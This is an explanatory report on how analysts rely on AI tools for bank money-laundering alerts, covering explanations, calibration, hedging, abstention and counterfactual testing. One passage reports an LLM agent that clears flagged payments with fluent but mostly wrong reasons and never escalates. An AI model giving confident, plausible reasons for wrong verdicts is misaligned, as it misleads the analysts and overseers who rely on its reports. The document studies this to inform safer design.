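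Romeo and Conti (2025) found a similar pattern in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions. In one of the studies, 92 radiologists read mammograms, and heatmaps helped only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heatmaps encouraged over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. Other studies in the review found that complex explanations overloaded people and very simple ones misled them.

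In an experiment on choosing job candidates, people who reviewed the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. Telling participants that the AI could make mistakes led them to check more. Emphasising their responsibility did not, which is evidence against Dratsch's suggestion that accountability reduces automation bias.

Romeo and Conti's search may have skewed the result somewhat. They looked for papers that mention automation bias, overreliance or cognitive bias, but a paper about an explanation that worked well might not use any of these terms. They also excluded conference papers, which include much of the research on interfaces.

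### Narratives written by a language model

OCBC first showed its analysts attribution charts next to the risk score. The analysts found the charts slow to interpret, so the bank had a language model turn the ten largest attributions into a short narrative. The analysts preferred the narrative. They said it helped them judge whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation, and it pointed out non-financial warning signs they did not usually monitor.

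Their preference shows that analysts will use narratives, but not that narratives improve their decisions, because the bank did not compare decisions made with and without them. The analysts confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts as mules, up from 61% under the old rules, but a better model alone could have produced that increase. Persuasive narratives could also have raised the rate by leading analysts to confirm innocent customers as mules, since the analysts who read the narratives also decided which alerts counted as correct.

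The narratives contained errors. OCBC compared three language models on 20 alerts, and independent evaluators scored the one it chose at 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 2.9 for completeness. The most common errors were exaggerating how much a fact had contributed, sometimes tenfold, and misinterpreting the ratio of money coming in to money going out. An analyst can catch a misinterpreted ratio by looking at the account, but needs the original attributions to catch an exaggerated contribution.

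All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the comparison could not show how the models describe innocent customers. This is a serious gap because the bank asks the model for red flags, supporting reasons and references to the evidence, but doesn't appear to ask for innocent explanations. A narrative in this format could list the sports club treasurer's 97 counterparties without mentioning that the payments arrive at the start of each season.

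Explanations in this field often get high ratings. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*, Na, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 24 reviewers to rate explanations that connect a cryptocurrency transaction to known patterns of suspicious activity. The reviewers found these clearer, more useful and more trustworthy than existing kinds of explanation. But people can value an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions, as the fraud analysts' confidence showed.

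A language model can also investigate the case and reach its own verdict. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, gave such an agent 60 simulated payments, half of them fraudulent, on which a conventional classifier was uncertain. The agent could look up the payment, the classifier's score and attributions, the accounts' connections, and the most similar past cases. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate" and give its reasons.

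The agent was right in 39 cases and never chose "escalate". Calling every payment with a score of at least 0.5 fraudulent would have been right in 43. The agent departed from the classifier eight times, always to clear a payment that the classifier had flagged as fraudulent, and six of those departures were wrong. Its stated reason each time was that the payment was closer to past legitimate cases than to past frauds. That reasoning is unreliable because a careful fraudster makes payments look ordinary, so a fraud can easily resemble a legitimate payment more closely than it resembles another fraud.

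Sharma calls the agent's coherent reasons a source of "misplaced confidence". That is plausible, but the study included no analysts, so it did not measure anyone's confidence. The six-to-two split could also be chance, since there were only eight disagreements, and the agent ran on Llama 3.3, which is well behind current models. The experiment does show that an agent can give a well-written reason for a wrong verdict. A bank should therefore compare an agent's verdicts with the plain score before it shows analysts the agent's reasons.

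### Analysts who kept using their own methods

Experts don't always rely only on the explanation an AI tool shows them. Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, studied six analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency who work out whether the same person committed several sexual offences. An AI tool ranked the 20 past offences most likely to be linked to a new one and showed how much each of five factors, such as distance and similarity of method, had contributed to each ranking.

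The tool's second display, a table of the offender's behaviour in each case, did not depend on the AI's predictions. Analysts had previously compiled such tables by hand. Across 16 sessions, they opened the display 279 times, nearly always to compare the new offence with a single past one. On the main screen, they looked most often at the case reference numbers, which they needed to find the offences in other databases. When a fault made one of the tool's charts show incorrect data, the analysts noticed and told the researchers.

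Like the Allegheny screeners, who caught faulty scores, these analysts had evidence of their own. But Woodhams and colleagues did not measure whether the analysts' conclusions were right. The analysts knew researchers were watching them and tracking their eyes, which may have made them more thorough. They usually had 75 to 120 minutes for each session. Even so, their habits varied widely. One analyst opened the behaviour table 38 times in a session, while another opened it once for 11 seconds.

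The behaviour table is the most useful feature for the bank to copy. The software did the tedious work of compiling it, and the analysts could then test the AI's suggestion with a method they already trusted. A table of the customer's payments, grouped by sender, date and amount, could help the bank check the AI's suggestion on an alert in the same way.

### Can experts rely on citations?

A citation should make an answer easier to check, because the reader can open the source. In the best-known test, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 questions to legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that link their answers to sources. Depending on the tool, between 17% and 33% of the answers either stated something false or cited a source that did not support the claim. Language models are much stronger now, so these rates are a poor guide to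 how often current tools fail, but the two kinds of error are still worth separating.

An invented case is easy to detect because a search for it finds nothing, but this helps only if someone runs the search. Lawyers have filed many documents that cite invented cases. The researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about AI-invented material passed 500 entries in late 2025. The database includes only filings in which someone noticed the problem, and there is no count of all AI-assisted filings, so it can't give an error rate.

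A real source that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch than a made-up one. The link works and the case exists, so the lawyer has to read the relevant passage to discover the mismatch. Several working links may discourage her from reading it, because they make it look as though someone has already checked the sources.

The same difference applies to a narrative about a bank customer. An analyst can verify "97 counterparties" in seconds if it links to a list of those counterparties. But if "activity inconsistent with the customer's profile" links to the whole customer file, she has to read the file and judge whether the activity fits the profile. Citations also can't alert her to facts that the narrative leaves out.

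### When is it worth checking an explanation?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as a choice about effort, an account that fits most of these results. A person can follow the output, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the output. In their account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it greatly reduces the effort of checking.

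As an invented example, suppose the tool is wrong on 10% of alerts, and each uncaught error is as bad for the analyst as 120 minutes of extra work. A complete review of the payments takes 20 minutes and catches every error, so it saves her an average of 0.10 × 120 = 12 minutes. That is less time than the review takes, so she follows the tool. Now suppose that links to the relevant payments let her check the output in four minutes and catch 80% of errors. This saves an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × 120 = 9.6 minutes, so checking is worthwhile. If reading a list of attributions takes one minute but catches only 5% of errors, it saves an average of 0.6 minutes, so she has no reason to read it carefully.

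The bank may lose far more from an error than the analyst's 120 minutes. If so, it would want the complete review and should give her time for it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 members of the public, who had to find the exit of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong one time in five. Some participants saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. The highlighted route did not detectably reduce overreliance in small and medium-sized mazes. It did reduce overreliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, because following a coloured line is far easier than searching a maze of that size.

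People followed wrong suggestions more often when the route was written as a list of directions ("left, up, right") than when it was highlighted. The list contained the same information but took more work to compare with the maze. In another of the experiments, overreliance fell when participants earned more for correct answers, as the account predicts.

In the maze task, the AI's highlighted route passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong, so anyone who followed the route could see the error. Most regulated decisions lack such a visible check. The attributions for a wrong fraud score, for example, look just like those for a right one. Knowing that the delivery address raised the score doesn't tell an analyst whether the cardholder made the purchase, which would explain why the fraud analysts gained nothing from six such facts. Jabbour's heatmaps did contain a comparable sign of error,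 but clinicians had to know how to recognise it.

Fok and Weld similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves on the AI's advice only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the advice is correct. Describing how a model works is therefore of limited use to someone deciding a case, though it can help the people who audit the model, as the example of age at OCBC suggests.

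A bank can use cognitive forcing, which makes accepting an output more work, together with good explanations that make outputs easier to check. Good explanations add less to the analyst's workload.

Every factual statement on the alert screen should link to the payments behind it, and ordinary software should calculate the figures so that a language model can't inflate them tenfold. The screen should separate these facts from inferences such as "possible mule activity", which analysts can't verify by following a link. It should also show the payments that least fit the suspicion, as a hypothesis-driven design does. Nobody has yet tested this design on money-laundering alerts. A bank can test it by planting known errors in a sample of alerts and counting how many its analysts catch.

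## How should a tool show that it may be wrong?

Links to the underlying payments help a bank analyst check an alert quickly, but she still has to decide which alerts need a closer look. A tool can help by showing how likely its output is to be wrong. In experiments, these signals have had clearer effects on how much people trust an answer than on how often they decide correctly. A list of the facts missing from the file is probably more useful to the analyst than a percentage chance of error. For some alerts, the tool should give no recommendation.

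### What does a confidence figure mean?

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the output is right. If a tool gives each of 200 alerts an 80% chance of needing a report, about 160 of them should turn out to need one. Researchers often summarise calibration as the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort outputs into bands by stated confidence, measure the gap in each band between average confidence and the share that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger bands more weight:

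ECE = Σ (outputs in band / all outputs) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a tool shows 90% confidence on 100 alerts and is right on 70 of them, then shows 60% confidence on another 100 and is right on 60. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is their average, 0.10.

A well-calibrated tool can still be useless. If 20 of a bank's 1,000 accounts are suspicious, a tool that gives every account a 2% chance of being suspicious is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish those 20 from the rest. The tool also needs *discrimination*, meaning that its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and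 1 is perfect.

### How a 90% accurate model can be wrong on most flags

Take the same 1,000 accounts and a model that catches 90% of the suspicious ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Suspicious | Not suspicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The model classifies 900 of the 1,000 accounts correctly, so its vendor can truthfully call it 90% accurate. Yet only 18 of its 116 flags, or about 16%, are right. This is because the *base rate*, the share of accounts that are suspicious, is low. Only 20 accounts are suspicious, while the model wrongly flags 10% of the 980 ordinary ones, which produces 98 false flags.

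An analyst who sees "90%" beside a flag will naturally read it as the chance that this customer is suspicious, but it is almost six times the actual chance. The figure would be correct if half the accounts were suspicious. A vendor that calibrates its model on a sample with that balance will produce confidence figures that are far too high for the bank's real accounts.

The flag is still informative because it raises the chance that an account is suspicious from 2% to 16%, and only 2 of the 884 unflagged accounts are suspicious. The bank could replace the percentage it shows the analyst with a count from its own cases, such as "18 of 116 flags like this one met the reporting standard". To produce that count, the bank needs cases with known answers, including some alerts that analysts closed.

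### Doubt about the facts, the model and the rule

A single percentage combines doubts that call for different responses. For example, the bank may not know whether the customer with 97 counterparties is the treasurer of a sports club. This doubt is about the facts, and a document or a call to the branch could settle it.

Even when the file is complete, the model's score for a customer who runs an international club is unreliable if the bank has few such customers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) separates the likelihood of an event from the uncertainty of the prediction. Finding 15 mules among 100 similar customers or 150 among 1,000 suggests a 15% likelihood in both cases, but the plausible range is roughly 9% to 23% for the smaller group and 13% to 17% for the larger.

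Finally, the analyst may doubt what the rule means. Even if the bank knew that exactly 16% of customers with this pattern were money mules, the analyst might not know whether that counts as "reason to suspect" a crime. More data about the customer or a better model would not settle this, because the answer depends on the law, the supervisor's guidance and the bank's own policy.

A percentage can hide this third doubt. If the screen shows "Close this alert: 84% confidence", the tool has treated a 16% chance of crime as too low to report, and the analyst may not notice that this was a legal judgement. The screen should state what the percentage refers to. The label "Chance that this is a mule account" leaves the legal question to the analyst, whereas "Chance that a report is required" does not.

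### How do developers get a confidence figure from a language model?

A conventional fraud model calculates a score for every case, but a language model produces text, so developers need another way to estimate its confidence. They have three main methods.

One way to estimate a model's confidence is to read its *token probabilities*. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the probabilities of A, B, C and D are a natural measure of confidence. These probabilities are harder to interpret when the answer is a paragraph, because a low probability may mean only that the sentence could have been worded in several ways. Many companies that sell access to models don't reveal them.

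Developers can instead prompt the model to output a confidence level, as a number or in words such as "probably". This takes few resources and works with any model.

The third method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If nine of ten runs conclude that the customer is a mule, the confidence is 90%. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and the method can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If the customer's file doesn't mention the sports club, all ten runs may reach the same wrong conclusion.

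*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on three sets of factual questions. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the sets for two of the models.

| Model and method | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, stated number | 0.29–0.33 | 0.74–0.81 |
| GPT-5-mini, hedging words | 0.21–0.34 | 0.60–0.81 |
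| GPT-5-mini, repeated answers | 0.11–0.26 | 0.71–0.81 |
| gpt-oss-120b, stated number | 0.31–0.56 | 0.71–0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120b, hedging words | 0.24–0.63 | 0.56–0.72 |
| gpt-oss-120b, token probabilities | 0.32–0.69 | 0.71–0.81 |
| gpt-oss-120b, repeated answers | 0.21–0.34 | 0.68–0.78 |

Agreement between repeated answers had the lowest calibration error on every set, but its confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 11 to 34 percentage points. The methods were better at ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct than at estimating that likelihood. A bank could therefore use the confidence scores to decide which alerts an analyst should read first, but should not display them until it has corrected them against its own cases. Both models are well behind the best ones now available, so current models may have different error rates.

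More recent work suggests that a model's hedging words have no fixed meaning. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each phrase, such as "I think", they measured the average consistency of a model's repeated answers when it used that phrase, then used that average to predict the model's consistency on new questions. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by an average of 0.11 on the same kind of task and 0.26 on a different kind. A bank that learns what the model's "probably" means for payments can't assume it means the same for customer documents.

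Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on this test, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12. But its phrases all stood for nearly the same level of consistency, so its choice of phrase gave a reader little information.

### How often do leading models guess?

A model could avoid some of these problems by declining to answer when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this, originally with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses. When a model fails to answer a question correctly, it may give a wrong answer, a partial answer or none. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of these failures that are wrong answers.

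Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for the previous model. Artificial Analysis' current results, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, list two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, at 4% on some settings. A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows more, because any model can lower its rate by declining more questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate at 8%.

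Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, at 79%. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, is 67, so it must give about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and decline or only partly answer about 9. It gives wrong answers to more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, but to only 12% of all questions, and a vendor could accurately quote either figure. The overall trend is clearly good. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above 0 a year earlier, and the firm has since removed the questions that had become too easy.

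Vendors' own figures can be very different. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, then 2% later the same day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the model's performance. OpenAI's 2% and Artificial Analysis's 51% come from different tests, so both can be accurate for the same model. Neither is the error rate for bank alerts, where the tool mostly reads the records it is given and relies less on memory.

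### What do readers infer from a fluent answer?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 participants to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Participants saw the model's explanations but not its internal confidence, which separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78 across three models. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations reached an AUC of only about 0.59 to 0.60, so much of the information about reliability in the models' probabilities did not reach them.

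Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. This is a concern for the drafted narratives on the analyst's screen, because longer narratives look more reliable.

Participants' judgements improved when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, for example when "I am not sure" appeared only on low-confidence answers. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting responses whose wording happened to match. However, participants' own answers, which they gave to some of the questions, were no more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, even if they suspected that the model's was wrong. A bank analyst is more able to find one if she has the records and the time to use them.

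### "I'm not sure, but..."

In an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But*, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. All but one group had help from a fictional AI search engine, and half of its answers were wrong. For two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

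| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. Participants without the AI still did best, which is unsurprising because the AI was no more accurate than chance. First-person hedges also made participants less willing to use the system again.

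The random hedges may have helped by making people warier of the AI in general. When the AI was wrong, participants who never saw hedges answered correctly 33% of the time. The first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time when the AI's answer had no hedge and 52% of the time when it had one.

The hedge also lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from 92.2% to 89.2% in the first-person group. Because the hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 when the AI was right, it would improve average accuracy only on answers with more than about a 26% chance of being wrong. For the impersonal wording, the same calculation gives about 43%. These thresholds are imprecise and come from an exploratory analysis, but they show why a tool that is usually right should not hedge everything, as a general disclaimer does. It should hedge only outputs that are much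 less reliable than the rest.

### Does the same wording work in every language?

Small changes in a tool's wording can greatly affect how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% when it began "I'm pretty confident it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, so each may come from only about 25 responses. Even so, a designer who treats "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" as synonyms could change how often people follow the tool.

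Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, 2025) found that phrases expressing certainty work differently in different languages. They prompted three models to express their certainty while answering the same exam questions in five languages. When GPT-4o used strongly confident wording, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. The smallest model was wrong 49% of the time when it used such wording, averaged across languages.

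They then asked bilingual people whether they would rely on an answer or look it up. Participants relied on strongly worded answers 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. GPT-4o hedged much more often in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do, but participants gave Japanese hedges less weight than English ones. Multiplying how often people relied on confident answers by how often those answers were wrong gives a risk of 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese.

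The product is only a rough guide, because the model and the people answered different questions and people may rely less on answers that look wrong. GPT-4o is also an old model, but the difference in how people read hedges doesn't depend on its age. A bank with offices in Tokyo and London should therefore test its wording in both languages instead of translating it.

### Marking words, steps or the whole answer

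A narrative about a customer can contain ten solid facts and one weak inference, and a single confidence figure can't show which is which. Marking uncertainty in more detail ought to help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people, nearly all with a university degree and none working in medicine. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared AI responses, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in each response or search the web before answering.

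One group of 48 saw no sign of uncertainty. Another saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer, based on a number the model stated. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own stated uncertainty. The last group saw the answer with doubtful words highlighted in red, based on token probabilities.

| What participants saw | Agreed with AI | Opened a link | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (of 5) | Correct |
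|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | No significant change | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | No significant change | No significant change | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Highlighting doubtful words made people agree with the AI more. Agreement rose at least about as much on wrong answers as on right ones, so the highlights did not improve people's judgement. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks reassure people. That would make sense if readers assume unhighlighted words are reliable. But those words can still be wrong, because token probabilities partly reflect word choice, and a model can assign very high probability to the wording of a false statement.

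Marking the reasoning steps reduced outside checking without raising agreement. Participants seem to have used the diagram instead of independent sources to judge the answer. A more favourable reading is that they skipped checks that would not have helped, since their accuracy was about the same. They also searched the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, so the diagram may have helped them decide when to check. But it didn't save them any significant time. In a regulated decision, less outside checking is a loss even when accuracy holds steady, because the expert has less evidence of her own to support the conclusion.

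The marks for steps and for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the three displays significantly changed accuracy or people's confidence in the AI's answers.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detail, because each display also estimated uncertainty differently and had a different visual form. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the estimates uncorrected, as many products do, so better-calibrated marks might work better. The questions were also very hard for lay people. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right. An experienced analyst might use the same marks more effectively, though nobody has shown this for bank alerts.

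### Which display suits a bank alert?

The bank can express its doubts about the customer with 97 counterparties in several ways:

| Design | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Number | "18 of 116 flags like this one met the reporting standard." |
| Verbal band | "Mule activity: unlikely." |
| Range | "Chance of mule activity: 9% to 23%." |
| Set of possibilities | "Not ruled out: mule account, club treasurer." |
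| Missing facts | "Not on file: the customer's role in any club; the identity of 31 counterparties." |
| Abstention | "No recommendation: too few similar customers." |

A number is precise, and the bank can check whether it is correct, but the analyst can't tell from it what to do next, and people often misread probabilities. A count such as 18 of 116 at least shows the base rate.

Words feel more natural than numbers, but they also suggest what to do. A 16% chance of mule activity is "unlikely" in ordinary English, so an analyst may close the alert, even though 16% could well be enough to give the bank reason to suspect a crime. The bank should not let a language model choose the word. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, the output of a simulated prediction system and asked them to pick from seven phrases running from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".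 The models usually gave the same phrase for the same input, but their choices often didn't follow the order of the probabilities. They did even worse when describing how uncertain the prediction was, and supplying the exact figures didn't solve the problem. Ordinary software can assign a fixed phrase to each range of probabilities and print the number beside it.

A range shows doubt about the model because it widens when the bank has seen fewer similar customers. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment on house valuations in which a plot of the possible values made people slow down and think more analytically.

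A set of possibilities keeps more than one explanation in view, much as a hypothesis-driven design does. A vendor might guarantee that the set contains the correct answer 90% of the time, but a tool could meet that guarantee and still miss every suspicious account. If 20 of 1,000 accounts are suspicious, a tool that always lists only "benign" would be right 98% of the time. The bank should ask how often the set contains the correct answer for suspicious accounts alone.

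Of these displays, only the list of missing facts tells the analyst what to check. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It describes a tool that turns the doubtful parts of a long AI answer into a ranked list, with a reason for doubt and a suggested next step for each item. Eighteen participants with limited time to check answers worked more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the task less demanding with the list than with plain confidence marks. The study was small and didn't involve regulated decisions. A list can include only the gaps the tool was designed to look for, so an empty list doesn't prove that the file is complete.

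For most alerts, the best combination is probably the count and the list of missing facts. The expert can use the count to judge how much weight a flag deserves and the list to see how to resolve the doubt. The word-level highlights are the hardest to justify, since they increased agreement without improving accuracy.

### When should the tool decline to answer?

*Abstention* means the tool gives no output and passes the case to a person. It also prevents the analyst from becoming fixed on a weak recommendation, because they never see it. The bank has to choose the confidence threshold below which the tool abstains. A higher threshold means fewer errors but more work for analysts.

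A hypothetical tool processes 1,000 alerts. It is 98% confident on 500 of them, 90% on 250, 80% on 150 and 60% on 100, and these figures are well calibrated. An analyst takes 20 minutes to investigate an alert with no recommendation and four minutes to check one with a recommendation. In this simplified example, her full investigations are always right and her quick checks never catch an error.

| Tool abstains below | Alerts fully investigated | Wrong outcomes | Analyst hours |
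|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstains | 0 | 105 | 67 |
| 70% confidence | 100 | 65 | 93 |
| 85% confidence | 250 | 35 | 133 |
| 95% confidence | 500 | 10 | 200 |

Each increase in the threshold costs more per error avoided. Moving from no abstention to 70% takes 40 extra minutes of work for each error avoided. Moving from 70% to 85% takes 80 minutes per error, and moving from 85% to 95% takes 160. A full investigation adds 16 minutes, so the tool should abstain whenever

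chance of error × cost of an error > 16 minutes

If an error is as bad as 120 minutes of extra work, the tool should abstain when its chance of error is above about 13%, which means its confidence is below about 87%. This makes 85% the best of the four options in the table.

This calculation is only as accurate as the tool's calibration. Suppose the tool is right on just 70% of the 250 alerts to which it gives 90% confidence. With the threshold at 85%, there would be 85 wrong outcomes instead of 35, and nothing on the screen would show the difference. A 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy is well within the range that Tao and colleagues found.

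A bank that uses a single threshold also treats missing a criminal and filing a needless report as equally bad. In the example of 1,000 accounts, the model is right about 99.8% of the accounts it doesn't flag. With a threshold of 95%, the tool would clear all 884 of them by itself and send the 116 flags to analysts. It would still make two errors, both of them clearing a suspicious customer whom nobody would then examine. The bank should therefore set a separate, stricter threshold for closing alerts. It should also have analysts fully investigate a random sample of the cases on which the tool is confident, without showing them its output. Otherwise the bank can't tell whether that confidence is still justified.

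## What can experts learn by testing scenarios in the tool?

Experts can do *scenario testing* in two ways. An analyst who doubts an output can change a fact in the live case and run the tool again. This can reveal what the output depends on, but there is only weak evidence that it improves decisions. Experts can also run the tool on a library of prepared cases whose right answers they have agreed in advance. A library takes more work to build, but it lets them measure how often the tool is wrong.

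### Changing the facts of one alert

Suppose a customer with a three-month-old account makes twelve cash deposits of $9,500 on separate days, totaling $114,000. He has told the bank that he runs a consultancy. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and splitting up deposits to avoid that report is a crime, even if the money comes from a legal source. The tool recommends "escalate" for scores of 70 or above, "keep monitoring" from 40 to 69, and "benign" below 40.

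The analyst changes the deposits to $8,900, the account's age to ten years and the business to a restaurant, first one at a time and then together. The scores in this example are invented.

| Each deposit | Age of account | Score if a consultancy | Score if a restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,500 | 3 months | 82 (the real alert) | 82 |
| $9,500 | 10 years | 74 | 74 |
| $8,900 | 3 months | 50 | 50 |
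| $8,900 | 10 years | 28 | 28 |

The two columns of scores are identical, so the model doesn't seem to use the stated type of business. The analyst should still consider it, because restaurants take in cash every day and consultancies rarely do. Since the score doesn't include the type of business, she can weigh it separately without counting it twice.

The size of the deposits has the largest effect. When she tries amounts in between, the score stays at 82 down to $9,000 and drops to 50 at $8,999. Twelve deposits of $8,999 total only $12 less than twelve of $9,000, but the recommendation changes from "escalate" to "keep monitoring".

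She would have missed how the facts interact if she had changed only one at a time. Smaller deposits alone lower the score by 32 points, and an older account alone lowers it by 8. If these effects simply added up, making both changes would lower the score to 42, or "keep monitoring", but it actually falls to 28, or "benign".

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes open-source software from Google for tests like these. Users can edit a case, rerun the model, find the most similar real case with a different output, and plot how the score changes as one fact varies. A researcher who tried it on a model in service found that the plot for one important fact was flat because a bug had stopped the live model from receiving that fact. The identical scores for the consultancy and the restaurant could have a similar cause, so the analyst should tell the team that runs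 the model.

Wexler and colleagues hoped to reach journalists and activists too, but found that users needed some experience with machine learning. Their case studies describe people investigating models and data, but don't show whether the tool helps an expert decide a case.

### The smallest change that changes the output

Software can also search for the smallest input change that would produce a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people this result as a *counterfactual explanation*, which they can use without knowing how the model works. In their example, a loan applicant learns that the lender refused her because she earned £30,000 and would have accepted her at £45,000.

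Let x be the real case, x′ an altered version, f the tool's output and y′ the output the search is looking for. The task is to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

The distance d measures how much the facts have changed. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each fact by how much that fact usually varies, then add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of fact k, which is the median of customers' distances from the fact's median value. This measure tends to produce explanations that change only a few facts, which makes them easier to read.

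When the output is a score, Wachter and colleagues search for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the score is far from the target y′, and the second is large when the facts have changed a lot. The software increases the weight λ until the score is close enough to the target.

In the cash deposit example, suppose the MAD is $1,000 for deposit size and five years for account age. Lowering each deposit by $501 is a distance of about 0.5 and changes the output to "keep monitoring". Making the account ten years old is a distance of about 2 and leaves the output at "escalate". The search would therefore report that the tool would have recommended "keep monitoring" if each deposit had been $8,999.

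This would show the analyst where a small change would alter the result, but it would be even more useful to a money launderer trying to avoid detection. Wachter and colleagues designed these explanations for people who may want to challenge a decision or change their circumstances, whereas a bank has to keep them from the customer in a money laundering case. Even for a loan applicant, the smallest change may not be the most helpful one, since *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people's choices depend on how difficult each change seems to them.

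Counterfactuals can also expose an unfair input. Wachter and colleagues trained a small model to predict law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-test scores. In their five examples, the counterfactuals for both Black students included changing their race to white, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students didn't include race. An analyst who saw only those three might wrongly conclude that the model didn't use race, because each counterfactual shows only some of the facts that affect an output.

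### The model's response is not the legal test

The analyst must decide whether the bank has reason to suspect that the customer is evading the reporting rule. The law sets no line at $9,000, so twelve deposits of $8,900 may be as suspicious as twelve of $9,500. She can learn about the model from the drop from 82 to 50, but if she treats it as a reason to worry less about the customer, she is using the model's cut-off in place of the legal test.

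The tests don't show what causes crime either. An older account lowers the score, perhaps because most of the money mules in the bank's past cases used new accounts. If criminals start buying old accounts, the model will keep giving those accounts lower scores. Wachter and colleagues say that their method uses no causal model and treats the facts as independent. They consider this good enough for someone checking a file for mistakes, but accept that experts choosing how to intervene, such as doctors, might eventually benefit from a causal model.

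### Do these tests improve decisions?

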